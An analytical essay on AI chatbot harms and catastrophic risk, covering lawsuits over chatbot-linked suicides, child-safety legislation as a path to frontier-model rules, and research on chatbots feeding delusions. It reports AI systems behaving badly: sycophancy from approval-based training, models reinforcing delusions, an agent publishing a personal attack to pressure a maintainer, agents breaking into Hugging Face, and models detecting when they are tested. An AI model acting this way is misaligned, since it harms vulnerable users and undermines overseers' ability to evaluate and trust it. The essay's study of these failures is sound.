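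They note that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. The veto is weaker evidence now, since Newsom signed a narrower law on catastrophic risk, SB 53, in September 2025. But he signed a law on companion chatbots two weeks later, which supports their broader point that a government can address both present harms and catastrophic risk.

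Swoboda and colleagues dispute the connecting premise. They argue that attention isn't always zero-sum, and that interest in AI ethics, measured by internet searches and funding, held steady or grew while concern about extinction rose. Later survey experiments also suggest this. Swoboda's team accepts that there are some trade-offs, since removing biased text from training data, for example, may do nothing to reduce extinction risk. One of the team, Risto Uuk, has a stake in the answer because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter.

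Overall they judge the distraction argument "largely unsupported", which looks fair for laws and public debate. They say much less about how companies divide their own staff and money, which is where the lawsuits allege neglect. If Carlton is right that competition explains the neglect, the view can be right even if the distraction argument is wrong.

### The danger that almost everyone missed

On 28 August 2025, two days after the Raines sued, the policy writer Dean Ball published *For All Issues So Triable* in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He called the case "the tort system working as designed", even though he had often criticised American tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, and still thought that frivolous claims could "squash" the AI industry.

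Ball's reason was that the experts had focused on other problems. He could find no mention of sycophancy in the European Union's AI Act, Colorado's AI law, or California's SB 1047 and SB 53. Funders had spent millions of dollars on AI safety, but almost none of it on the problems in the Raine case. Researchers had better methods for measuring whether a model could help someone build a bioweapon than for deciding how a chatbot should treat a troubled teenager. Legislators had passed laws against AI election manipulation, though he knew of very few examples of it. He included his own writing in the criticism.

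The search for one word slightly overstates the gap. The EU's AI Act bans some AI systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting their age or disability, and that might cover part of what the families allege. Researchers at Anthropic had measured sycophancy in language models by 2022. But hardly anyone seems to have predicted what sycophancy might do to a distressed person over thousands of messages. A reader commenting on the essay in Hyperdimensional wrote that nearly everyone trying hard to predict AI's dangers had missed this one or not made it a priority.

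If talk of extinction had crowded out present harms, the critics who called it a distraction should have foreseen the danger to suicidal teenagers, but mostly they didn't. The *Nature* editors warned about biased decisions and surveillance. Richards and colleagues listed surveillance, disinformation, military misuse and the effects on workers. They also included manipulation, but the example they developed was scammers using AI to deceive people. Had funders taken these critics' advice in 2023, the money would probably have gone to the problems they listed, with very little going to protect suicidal teenagers.

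There were exceptions. The writer of a post republished on the blog jmason.ie (2025) accuses companies of ignoring researchers' warnings ever since ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist and that some users confided in. Gebru and her co-authors warned in 2021 that people read meaning into fluent machine text. The researchers identified the right mechanism but did not predict the deaths now before the courts.

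So Ball's observation is mainly evidence that forecasting is hard. The charge of neglect is stronger after October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, about six months before Adam Raine died. From then on, any company with a popular chatbot had reason to check how its own product responded to suicidal users, without needing a forecast. If OpenAI didn't check, it failed to respond to a known danger, and talk of extinction is a poor excuse for that.

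Ball doesn't think one concern displaced the other. He told a reader who asked that the two need not be "rivalrous" and that research on them is complementary. He also proposed legislation to guide judges and technical standards for how chatbots should treat children and people in distress.

### Why courts cannot rank risks

Ball's argument for lawsuits depends on their addressing only harm that has already occurred, which is also the main objection to using them as a guide to priorities. Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii, encountered this limit when he asked a court to act before anyone was hurt.

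Hunt had spent two years trying to persuade state legislators to create an Office of AI Safety. In May 2025 he sued OpenAI in federal court, asking the court to keep the company's products out of Hawaii until it adopted safety measures. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he argued for precaution "because it may be too late if we wait". His claims included design defect and failure to warn. The Raines made both claims in their own suit three months later. OpenAI answered that Hunt's nuisance claim could not cover "potential and abstract harm", according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025).

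Judge Jill Otake of the US District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) on 17 September 2025 because Hunt lacked standing. To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must have a concrete and personal injury that has happened or is imminent, that the defendant caused, and that the court can remedy. Otake quoted a judge who had told the plaintiffs in an earlier AI case that they were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting". She found Hunt's alleged harms too speculative, and emphasised each "could" and "may" in his complaint to show it. She also found that the harms would affect him no differently from anyone else in Hawaii, and that a ban on OpenAI would leave other companies free to offer similar systems there.

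Otake found that Hunt was the wrong person to bring the risks before her, not that the risks were small. A court's silence about a danger therefore does not show how large the danger is. She let Hunt try again. He filed an amended complaint, and on 9 October the court ordered OpenAI to respond, according to *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (Mealey's, 2025).

State courts can be more open, and several plaintiffs have sued there since the Hugging Face break-in. A public-interest law non-profit sued OpenAI in September 2026, as Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reported. On 12 November four advocacy groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

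The groups' lawyers want to prevent catastrophe, but Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with incidents that have already happened. After the Hugging Face incident, it lists an attempt to hack a university's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups may also struggle to establish standing, because California's unfair-competition law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. However, the state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an advocacy group can qualify by diverting resources to counter an unlawful practice.

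California's attorney general can sue without having been injured himself, but even he acted only after an attack, and against only one company. OpenAI's complaint that it was singled out is self-serving, but it resembles Otake's point that an order against one developer does little about a risk that several developers create.

Supporters of liability can reply that the prospect of damages makes companies careful in advance, and that a court doesn't have to understand a model's inner workings. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior compares such cases to a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a judge can infer fault from the event itself. This is persuasive for harms of ordinary size, but it fails when the damage would exceed what a company could pay, because bankruptcy then caps the penalty. Platkin LLP notes that Anthropic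 told prospective investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Liability also fails in the case of extinction, which would leave nobody to sue or be sued.

Courts do not rank present harms reliably either. A death with a saved transcript and a grieving family makes a strong case. Disinformation and mass surveillance, which the present-harm community ranked among its top concerns in 2023, do a little harm to each of millions of people, and few of them could show the personal injury that Hunt lacked.

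## The view that everyday harm cases open the way to rules on catastrophic risk

Legislatures, unlike Judge Otake, can act on a danger before it has hurt anyone in particular. Some people in the catastrophic-risk community think the chatbot cases will persuade legislatures to do so. They expect harm to children to alarm politicians of every party and lead to laws that end the presumption that governments should leave AI alone. Legislatures could then apply the tools in those laws, such as testing before release, audits, disclosure and liability, to models that might help someone build a bioweapon or that might escape human control.

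Max Tegmark, a physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, testified before Canada's House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics on 2 February 2026. Asked where lawmakers should begin, he said he would start with child safety because it is "so incredibly politically salient and winnable right now", according to the committee's *Evidence* (2026). Under his proposal, companies would have to test chatbots for children much as drug companies test a new pill. Once that precedent existed, lawmakers could add rules against selling models that can teach terrorists to make bioweapons or that could overthrow a government.

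In March, after a father sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, Tegmark told Axios that such cases could break "the taboo that AI must always be unregulated". He conceded that the likely rules, such as pre-release tests for specific harms, are narrower than the broad safety testing some people want. Breaking the taboo could therefore still leave catastrophic risk unregulated.

Tegmark cited the scandal over thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused severe birth defects, and told the committee that it led to the creation of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In fact the FDA already existed and had kept thalidomide off the American market. The scandal did help persuade Congress in 1962 to demand stronger evidence for all new drugs, which supports his idea that alarm about one product can change the rules for a whole industry. But Congress was strengthening an agency that already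 reviewed new drugs, and no American agency has a comparable legal duty to review every new AI model.

### Agreement about children

Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* reports that 90% of Americans want Congress to put protecting children from AI ahead of growth in the technology sector. Tegmark calls the alliance "Bernie to Bannon", after the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and in February he thought Congress would probably pass something in 2026. But Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reports that by late June Congress was running short of chances to pass major legislation on children's online safety or AI that year. Politicians who want to protect children still disagree about how to do it.

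Some campaigners think they can win rules on catastrophic risk without first campaigning on child safety. Gabriel Alfour works with ControlAI, which seeks binding rules on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026), he wrote that the group had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers and that 112 had backed a campaign that openly discussed extinction. He said that people who had advised the group to focus on "current issues" were wrong. This is good evidence that politicians will listen to the argument about extinction, though backing a campaign is a much smaller commitment than voting for a law.

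*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the opposite view but praises ControlAI's results. It argues that stories of total extinction leave people feeling powerless because there is no victim to rescue. It also cites a survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Campaigners' choice of message is only one of many possible causes of that fall.

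### Whether the taboo breaks

The best evidence that concern for children can weaken the presumption against regulation comes from 2025, when Republicans in Congress tried to impose a moratorium on state AI regulation. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises families on technology, joined AI-safety groups such as Encode AI in a letter asking senators to drop the moratorium, arguing that unregulated technology had already harmed "generations of children". Faegre Drinker's *Potential challenges to state AI laws* (2025) recounts that the Senate overwhelmingly rejected it. The letter was one of many pressures on senators, but the result kept states free to write laws on catastrophic risk as well as child safety.

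Danny Weiss, chief advocacy officer of Common Sense Media, told Transformer that concern for children had made safety "a conversation in AI", alongside the question of how to win a race against China.

The popularity of child safety can also help people who want fewer rules. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the White House offered to support federal online-safety laws if Congress blocked state AI laws. IAPP's *The plan to trade kids safety rules for AI preemption* identifies Senator Marsha Blackburn, a longtime supporter of online-safety laws, as the White House's negotiating partner. Such a deal could protect children but leave catastrophic risk less regulated than before, depending on how much state law it blocked. Axios found that the proposal was meeting resistance from lawmakers, advocates and some administration officials.

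By September, Senate negotiators had a draft closer to what Tegmark wants. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, though it would also override state laws. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, which gave senators a reason to want the power to block models even if no chatbot had ever harmed a child. The attack may also explain some of the change Tegmark described in a Time magazine quote reprinted in the Future of Life Institute newsletter *Dangerously close*. He said he had seen more change in American policymaking in three months than in the previous decade, but those months probably included the attack.

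Legislators in some states were willing to regulate catastrophic risk directly, without needing child safety as a first step. In spring 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315 with support from both parties. Faegre Drinker (2026) describes it as the first American requirement for independent audits of frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models. California's SB 53 came before the state's companion-chatbot law. The chatbot cases may still have made such votes easier.

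### What the Future of Life Institute has done

The institute has put much of Tegmark's plan into practice. On 9 March 2026 it announced a partnership with Florida's state agencies. *Governor DeSantis Directs Florida State Agencies to Partner* (Hardin, 2026) described it as the first of its kind between a governor's office and a leading AI safety organisation. The partners would write a curriculum to help crisis counsellors recognise harm from chatbots. They would also create a form for anyone to report such harm to the state, and officials would use the reports to inform later legislation.

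The form could give legislators more than a handful of lawsuits to work from. But people who fill it in will often be guessing what caused an illness, and a form for harm from companion apps is unlikely to reveal much about dangerous capabilities.

Later in 2026 the institute launched Exhibit AI, a free website that tracks more than 200 lawsuits over AI, along with regulatory actions and precedents. It is meant for lawyers, researchers, journalists and people harmed by AI.

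Anthony Aguirre, the institute's chief executive, told the Canadian committee that nobody builds the capacity to test and certify AI models while no law requires it, because the testers would have no customers. He suggested starting small, perhaps with child-safety testing. By this argument, a child-safety law helps with catastrophic risk mainly by creating experienced testers and officials, even if it doesn't cover bioweapons.

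### What could transfer from the model bill

On 24 July 2026 the institute published its *Safe AI for Kids Act*, a model bill for state legislatures. Despite its title, the bill covers any conversational AI available to the general public, which would include ChatGPT and Gemini. It bars a company from releasing one until an independent evaluator certifies it. A failed child-safety test could therefore keep a general-purpose chatbot from adults too.

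The table shows how the main provisions would work if legislators extended them to dangerous capabilities.

| Provision in the model bill | Could it transfer to frontier models? |
| --- | --- |
| The state assigns the evaluator, which the company can neither choose nor pay directly | Yes |
| Evaluators try to defeat the safeguards, including in long conversations | Yes, with new tests and different experts |
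| Companies need a new evaluation every year and after any substantive change to the model | Yes |
| The state publishes the evaluation reports | Mostly, but it would have to withhold details that could help attackers |
| A company cannot defend itself by saying that its model acted autonomously | Yes |
| A company is liable for injuries to users even if it took all reasonable care | Partly, because other victims would have to show that it broke the law |
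| Evaluation happens before public release | Partly, because it misses models that a company uses only internally |
| The evaluation covers five categories of harm to minors | No, legislators would have to add categories |

The five categories are mental health, physical harm, the handling of children's data, age-appropriate design and financial exploitation. Physical harm includes violence towards others, so an evaluator might ask whether a chatbot would help a teenager make a weapon. But none of the categories covers cyberattacks or loss of control. Categories for these would be easy to draft, and Tegmark proposes adding them once the precedent exists.

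Changing when testing happens would be harder. No customer was using the models that attacked Hugging Face, so the Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act* would not have required anyone to evaluate them. A law to prevent such attacks would have to apply during training or internal testing, when companies have much stronger grounds for objecting that the state is supervising their research.

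The technical limits of testing are also an obstacle. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal who testified beside Tegmark, said that existing tests can show that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Evaluators can simulate thousands of conversations with a children's chatbot to estimate how often it responds badly, and a state can decide what failure rate it will accept. A low estimated rate is much less reassuring when a single failure could be catastrophic, especially if the model may behave differently because it recognises the test.

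### A patchwork of laws, or one design process

Weiss compares audits of AI models to safety tests for car seats. If a child flies through the window during the test, he told Transformer, "then you can't use that car seat". His organisation had lobbied for a California bill, AB 1064, that originally required safety audits of AI products. Legislators weakened the bill, and Newsom still vetoed it, saying it could unintentionally ban children from using such products. Weiss thinks testers who ask what harm a product does would find dangers well beyond those to children.

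The comparison works well for an audit before sale, but less well for Weiss's larger hope. Engineers know what happens in a crash and can reproduce it, but testing the seat doesn't show whether the car's brakes work. Similarly, a chatbot could pass every test of how it treats a distressed teenager and still be able to find unknown flaws in software.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2024, is glad that lawmakers take child safety seriously but worries about "a patchwork of different laws targeting different risks in different ways". Transformer adds that such laws could impose conflicting requirements on companies and leave gaps in coverage. For instance, the institute's model bill requires companies to delete conversations after a year, with narrow exceptions, but a law on bioweapons might require them to keep suspicious conversations longer. Brundage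 would ideally begin with federal rules on transparency and auditing for frontier companies and address risks to children within those rules, which is nearly the reverse of Tegmark's order.

Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, offers a partial answer in the same article, although she was not replying to Brundage directly. She distinguishes regulating the harms a product causes from regulating how it is designed, and prefers the second because it "future proofs" the rules against risks nobody has thought of yet. A single duty to design products safely would also be less of a patchwork than a separate law for each injury. She points out that flattery and persuasion affect adults too, so adults would also benefit from rules written for children.

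Livingstone's answer is strongest for manipulation, where the dangers to children and to everyone else have much in common. It is weaker for capabilities that have little to do with conversation. Even under a rule about process, someone has to decide what to look for, and most experts overlooked the dangers of sycophancy. Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *On AI and Children* that he knew of no children's online safety advocate who had said anything about coding agents, AI programs that write and run software. Those agents are much closer to the Hugging Face attack than companion chatbots are.

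### Whether a first law leads to a second

Tegmark's plan assumes that politicians who have passed one AI law will want to pass another. Leicht, in *AI & Child Safety*, an essay written after the Raine suit, argues that they might stop after the first. He sees child safety as a rare opportunity to make broader rules for advanced AI, but expects companies to support narrow fixes such as age checks and parental controls to relieve the political pressure. Once a law requires these fixes, he argues, a company can blame the next injury on a child who evaded the controls or on careless parents.

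Some evidence supports Leicht's prediction about companies. Futurism's *Open Secrets* describes the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition as a front for OpenAI. Josh Golin of the advocacy group FairPlay for Kids refused to join after learning of the company's involvement, saying he did not want OpenAI "to write their own rules for how they interact with children". OpenAI's support suggests that companies see some child-safety laws as tolerable, though it does not make a proposal bad.

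*How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, looks for evidence that weak rules lead to strong ones and finds it inconclusive. It cites a 1983 meta-analysis of the "foot-in-the-door" effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. The results were mixed, with some pointing in the opposite direction. Historical examples are also inconclusive, because a change in public attitudes could have produced both the weak law and the strong one. The essay still supports weak rules, but warns that legislators who pass them may feel they have done enough.

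The breadth of the coalition makes that more likely. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the AI safety movement's new allies do not necessarily share its most extreme fears. A parents' group that gets the child-safety law it wanted may have no reason to campaign for rules on bioweapons.

### The charge of opportunism

Ball suspects some campaigners of exploiting public feeling about children. He wrote that certain political actors, whom he did not name, see themselves as fighting a broader war against AI and treat child safety as "a useful entry point". Dossier's *The AI Safety Racket*, an openly partisan article, calls the child-safety case for Utah's HB 286 "mere window dressing" because the bill targeted large frontier developers and resembled California's SB 53.

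Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House pressures Utah to drop kids AI safety bill* responds that the White House had tried to stop a law that would protect children. It says the bill required a comprehensive child-safety plan, whistleblower protections, and plans for cybersecurity threats. The critics are therefore right that the bill did more than protect children, but protecting children was a real part of it.

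The Future of Life Institute's own defence is that the injuries are real. When Hardin announced the Florida partnership, the institute's co-founder Meia Chita-Tegmark, who studies child development and how people interact with AI, said that chatbots had repeatedly led to suicidal, delusional and violent thoughts. Aguirre also sees a connection between everyday and catastrophic harms. He told the Canadian committee that the basic risk is machines replacing people in roles machines should not fill, first as therapists and companions and eventually as decision-makers.

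Tegmark explained his strategy in a public hearing, so he can hardly be accused of hiding it. He chose child safety partly because it was winnable, but a campaigner can have tactical reasons and also care about children. The accusation could still do practical damage, because if legislators come to suspect that every child-safety bill is also meant to regulate frontier models, the cross-party support his plan depends on will be harder to keep.

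## The view that chatbots feeding delusions are evidence of an alignment failure

Tegmark's plan depends on voters and legislators caring about injured children. Another argument from the catastrophic-risk community is technical and would hold even if chatbots had harmed only a few people. It concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what its developers intend. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody knows how to do this reliably, and that a superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone.

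An online supplement to the book, *AI-Induced Psychosis* (2025), treats chatbots that feed delusions as a case study. Yudkowsky and Soares don't argue there that small social harms now foretell larger ones later. They point out that chatbots have also done a lot of good, such as helping with diagnoses that had stumped doctors. What interests them is that the developers did not want this behaviour and had trouble stopping it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

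1. Developers did not want their chatbots to feed delusions.
2. When asked, the chatbots can explain why feeding a delusion is wrong and how to avoid it.
3. They do it anyway, and kept doing it for months while their developers tried to make them stop.
4. So training gave the models tendencies other than the ones the developers intended.
5. The same methods will leave a similar gap in far more capable systems, where it could be fatal.

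Proponents of this view compare the chatbot to a man called John, who agrees that it is harmful to tell someone close to psychosis that he is a genius, but then says that to his friends. They argue that nobody should give John great power, even if he treats most people well and the friends he harmed were already vulnerable, so their argument does not depend on how many people were hurt.

Soares applied this view to Adam Raine's death, telling the Guardian, "That is not a behaviour the creators wanted" (Milmo, 2025, *Warning over mental health impact of AI chatbots*). This is hard to reconcile with the Raines' complaint, which blames deliberate design choices. If their lawyers prove that OpenAI meant to make users dependent, the case will be weaker evidence that developers cannot fully control what training produces. A middle possibility is that the company wanted people to keep coming back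 but did not want any of them to lose touch with reality.

### How training on approval produces flattery

The best-documented example of unwanted flattery is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 and withdrew within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such updates. OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned to predict text and trains it on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, others measure whether users like it, and OpenAI chooses how much each one counts.

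The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. As an invented example, suppose an honest reply to a bad business plan scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If approval counts for a tenth of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 7.6 to 6.3. If it counts for half, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.5 to 6. Over many prompts, the model learns to flatter without anyone having asked it to.

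OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem because none of them measured sycophancy and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. A test based on user approval tends to pass a model that training has made better at winning approval. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called "the wrong call".

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. The company replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" with one to avoid flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

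### Tests with simulated users

Stories of chatbots feeding delusions continued after the rollback, and in August 2025 researchers began to compare models. Tim Hua had xAI's model Grok 4 play nine users whose delusions worsened over twelve messages. One was a data analyst who believed she had found a hidden pattern in prime numbers and ended up planning to sell her house. Grok 4 also graded the replies of eleven models on whether they recommended professional help, how hard they pushed back (from 0 to 2), how far they confirmed the delusion (from 0 to 4), and nine criteria drawn from a therapy manual.

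DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, did worst by far and encouraged a user who planned to leap off a mountain. GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, firmly rejected the delusions, but more bluntly than the manual advised. Chung later repeated the test in a student project, using models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

Spiral-Bench, a test similar to Hua's by the researcher Sam Paech, simulates 30 conversations with an impressionable user. The Decoder reported scores above 86 for GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3, and 22.4 for a version of DeepSeek-R1. Claude Sonnet 4 did well in Hua's test but poorly in Spiral-Bench, so a model's score evidently depends a good deal on which simulated user the test uses.

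*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) used a much longer conversation. A researcher spent 116 turns playing "Lee", who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, while an earlier ChatGPT model went along with him. The team then gave five other models none, some or all of this conversation, presenting the chatbot's replies as each model's own, and added a test message, such as one about a plan to stop taking psychiatric medication. Human raters scored the responses from 0 to 3 for risky and protective behaviour, without knowing which model had written each one.

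| Model | Average risk | Average safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

The risk score for the original May 2024 version of GPT-4o rose from 0.77 with no earlier conversation to 2.12 with all of it, so the extra reward signal of April 2025 cannot be the whole explanation. Flattery cannot be the whole explanation either, because Nicholls and colleagues found that praise for the user did not reliably accompany the other risky behaviours. A chatbot can reinforce a delusion without complimenting the user if it takes the delusion as the starting point for its next reply.

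### Do the models know better?

Experiments can test the claim that chatbots "know better" more directly than the rest of the argument. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) simulated 30 users based on published cases, each in two versions, one delusional and the other equally distressed but not delusional. When the researchers told the models to assess the user's distress before replying, the models rated it as moderate or higher in at least 88% of messages from the most dangerous phase, whether or not the user was delusional.

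They then behaved very differently. OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, directed distressed users towards help in 37.2% of its replies during that phase, but in only 8.3% if the user was also delusional. This looks like the gap between knowledge and behaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

But delusions are harder to detect than distress. When the researchers asked OLMo to look for delusions, it missed 80% of the messages that contained them, so it failed partly because it didn't detect them. Across the four weaker models, checking for delusions and then getting advice on how to reply did reduce how often they confirmed one. This suggests the models could respond better but usually didn't unless prompted.

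With no earlier conversation, GPT-4o, the model in many of the lawsuits, correctly told Nicholls and colleagues' simulated user that it had no consciousness or emotions. After the full conversation, it claimed to be an emerging mind. When the researchers described real cases of harm and asked it to judge its own replies, it defended them.

Nicholls and colleagues offer an explanation that does not require the model to have a fixed aim. A language model continues the text it is given, and after a hundred turns of shared fantasy the most natural continuation is more fantasy. Grok's written reasoning sometimes described the user as playing a role. If this explanation is right, some of these failures come from the model mistaking a sick person for someone co-writing fiction. They are still alignment failures in the broad sense, since no developer wanted them, but they are weaker evidence of the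 "weird, alien drives" that Yudkowsky and Soares infer.

### How newer models do

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm. Each model read excerpts of up to 20 messages and wrote the chatbot's next reply, which another model judged. GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions or showed related behaviour in 15.6% of replies. The figure was 50.3% for GPT-4o, 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 70% for a version of Grok 4.20.

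The rate was 86.2% in the original chats, most of which were with GPT-4o. Comparing later models with that figure exaggerates their improvement, because the researchers picked these excerpts for the chatbot's bad behavior. GPT-4o itself did much better when it answered the same messages again. It is fairer to compare only models' new answers to these messages, and OpenAI's progress is still large on that comparison.

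It is also incomplete. GPT-5.4 almost never encouraged violence or self-harm, but it actively discouraged them in only 63.2% of the relevant replies. Newer and larger models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.7 showed behaviour such as romantic affection towards the user in 27% of replies, twice the rate of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In Aquilina and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of replies.

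The findings on long conversations conflict. Nicholls and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 became more protective as Lee's conversation grew longer. Moore and colleagues found that adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. Lee's conversation escalates steadily towards an obvious crisis, which may make the danger easier to detect than in a real person's rambling chats. If so, results from real chats are better evidence of how models behave in long conversations.

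None of these tests cover models released after June 2026, and they mostly use the developer interface, which can behave differently from the consumer app. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, responds more safely than its predecessor in higher-risk conversations.

### The reply that the training worked

Others who worry about advanced AI think the same behaviour shows that training succeeded. Companies trained chatbots to do what people liked, and people like an enthusiastic, agreeable chatbot, much as they like games designed to keep them spending. But approval is only a rough proxy for a person's good, and the harder a company optimises for approval, the more the two diverge. On this view, the fault lies in the target and in the business incentive to choose it. A chatbot that tells people what they want to hear is also much closer to what its makers intended than a machine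 pursuing some alien goal.

Alignment researchers would call this a failure of outer alignment, meaning that the developers chose the wrong target. In a failure of inner alignment, the target is right but the system learns to pursue something else. Yudkowsky and Soares lean towards inner misalignment, since they write that "you don't get what you train for".

The April 2025 update fits the wrong-target reading better, because OpenAI gave more weight to approval and got a model that sought it. The wide gap between companies' models in December 2025 also suggests that priorities matter, since the companies use broadly similar methods. Nicholls and colleagues call the harm "preventable" for this reason, and say other developers should now match the safer models. But choosing a better target is hard. Platformer reported that OpenAI's panel of clinicians disagreed up to 29% of the time about whether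 a reply was desirable.

Long delusional conversations fit this explanation less well. Users mostly rate single answers, so their ratings probably didn't cover replies a hundred turns into a shared fantasy. In those conversations, the model is applying habits from training to a situation that its training barely covered, which is closer to what worries Yudkowsky and Soares. Both kinds of failure probably contribute.

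The two readings call for different research. If the target is wrong, companies need better measures of what is good for users, more help from clinicians, and outside pressure that makes flattery less profitable. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but a person deep in a delusion may be satisfied for months. If training produces tendencies that nobody chose, better targets will not be enough. Researchers also need to learn how trained behavior carries over to new situations, and to look for unwanted tendencies inside the model before they appear in conversations.

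The wrong-target reading is not very reassuring about the future either. A company that picks a bad target for a chatbot can withdraw the update four days later, but it might not be able to do that with a system capable of resisting.

### Whether a fix would tell us about deception

Yudkowsky and Soares expected companies to get the problem mostly under control with patches, and then to have to keep patching other unwanted behaviour as it appeared. The improvement since 2025 is consistent with their view but is only weak evidence for it, because almost everyone expected companies to work on a fault that was bringing them lawsuits and bad press.

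The whack-a-mole prediction is harder to check. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that sycophancy had fallen markedly in Claude Sonnet 5, while replies that were too discouraging or moralising had become slightly more common. That month it also found that two other new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, which it largely addressed by changing the system prompt. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than its recent models. This is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares predicted, but most complicated software also gets worse in some ways as it improves.

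Fixing sycophancy is weak evidence that developers can fix deception, because sycophancy is easy to see. Users post screenshots of it, and researchers can score it from a transcript. A model that deceives its developers could pass a similar test by behaving well whenever it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, though this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

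A failure to stop chatbots from feeding delusions would have been more informative. If companies could not fix a visible fault that they understood fairly well, even under heavy public pressure, they would have little hope of fixing a hidden one.

Power-seeking may have even less to do with flattery. Anthropic (2026), in an account of its search for misbehaviour in AI agents, describes an agent that proposed a change to a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. Training a model to flatter less would not obviously prevent such an attack. OpenAI's progress on delusions also did not stop its agents from breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026.

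## The view that these stories pull safety work off course

The Hugging Face attack could persuade someone worried about catastrophe that the lawsuits had led OpenAI to work on the wrong problem. Some civil libertarians have a different complaint, that vivid accounts of suicides make companies and legislators so cautious that ordinary users suffer. These groups would make poor allies, since people worried about catastrophe want tighter control of the most capable models and many civil libertarians distrust any new controls.

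### An argument with few defenders

The crowding-out argument is that everyday harms take time and attention away from catastrophic risks. An engineer who spends a month on ChatGPT's replies to suicidal users cannot spend that month testing whether a model can break into a computer network. Senate hearing days and newspaper front pages are also limited. The usual fixes for everyday harms, such as hotline numbers, age checks and refusals to discuss self-harm, do nothing about a model's dangerous capabilities. In 2023, the present-harm community made the reverse complaint, that attention to catastrophic risks was crowding out work on present harms.

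Hardly anyone defends it in print, at least about the chatbot cases. Leicht comes nearest, warning that "whack-a-mole solutions gradually strip political salience from important issues". But he objects to narrow fixes, not to the attention, which he wants legislators to use for broader rules. (Brundage's worry about a patchwork of laws is different again, because it concerns rules that conflict.)

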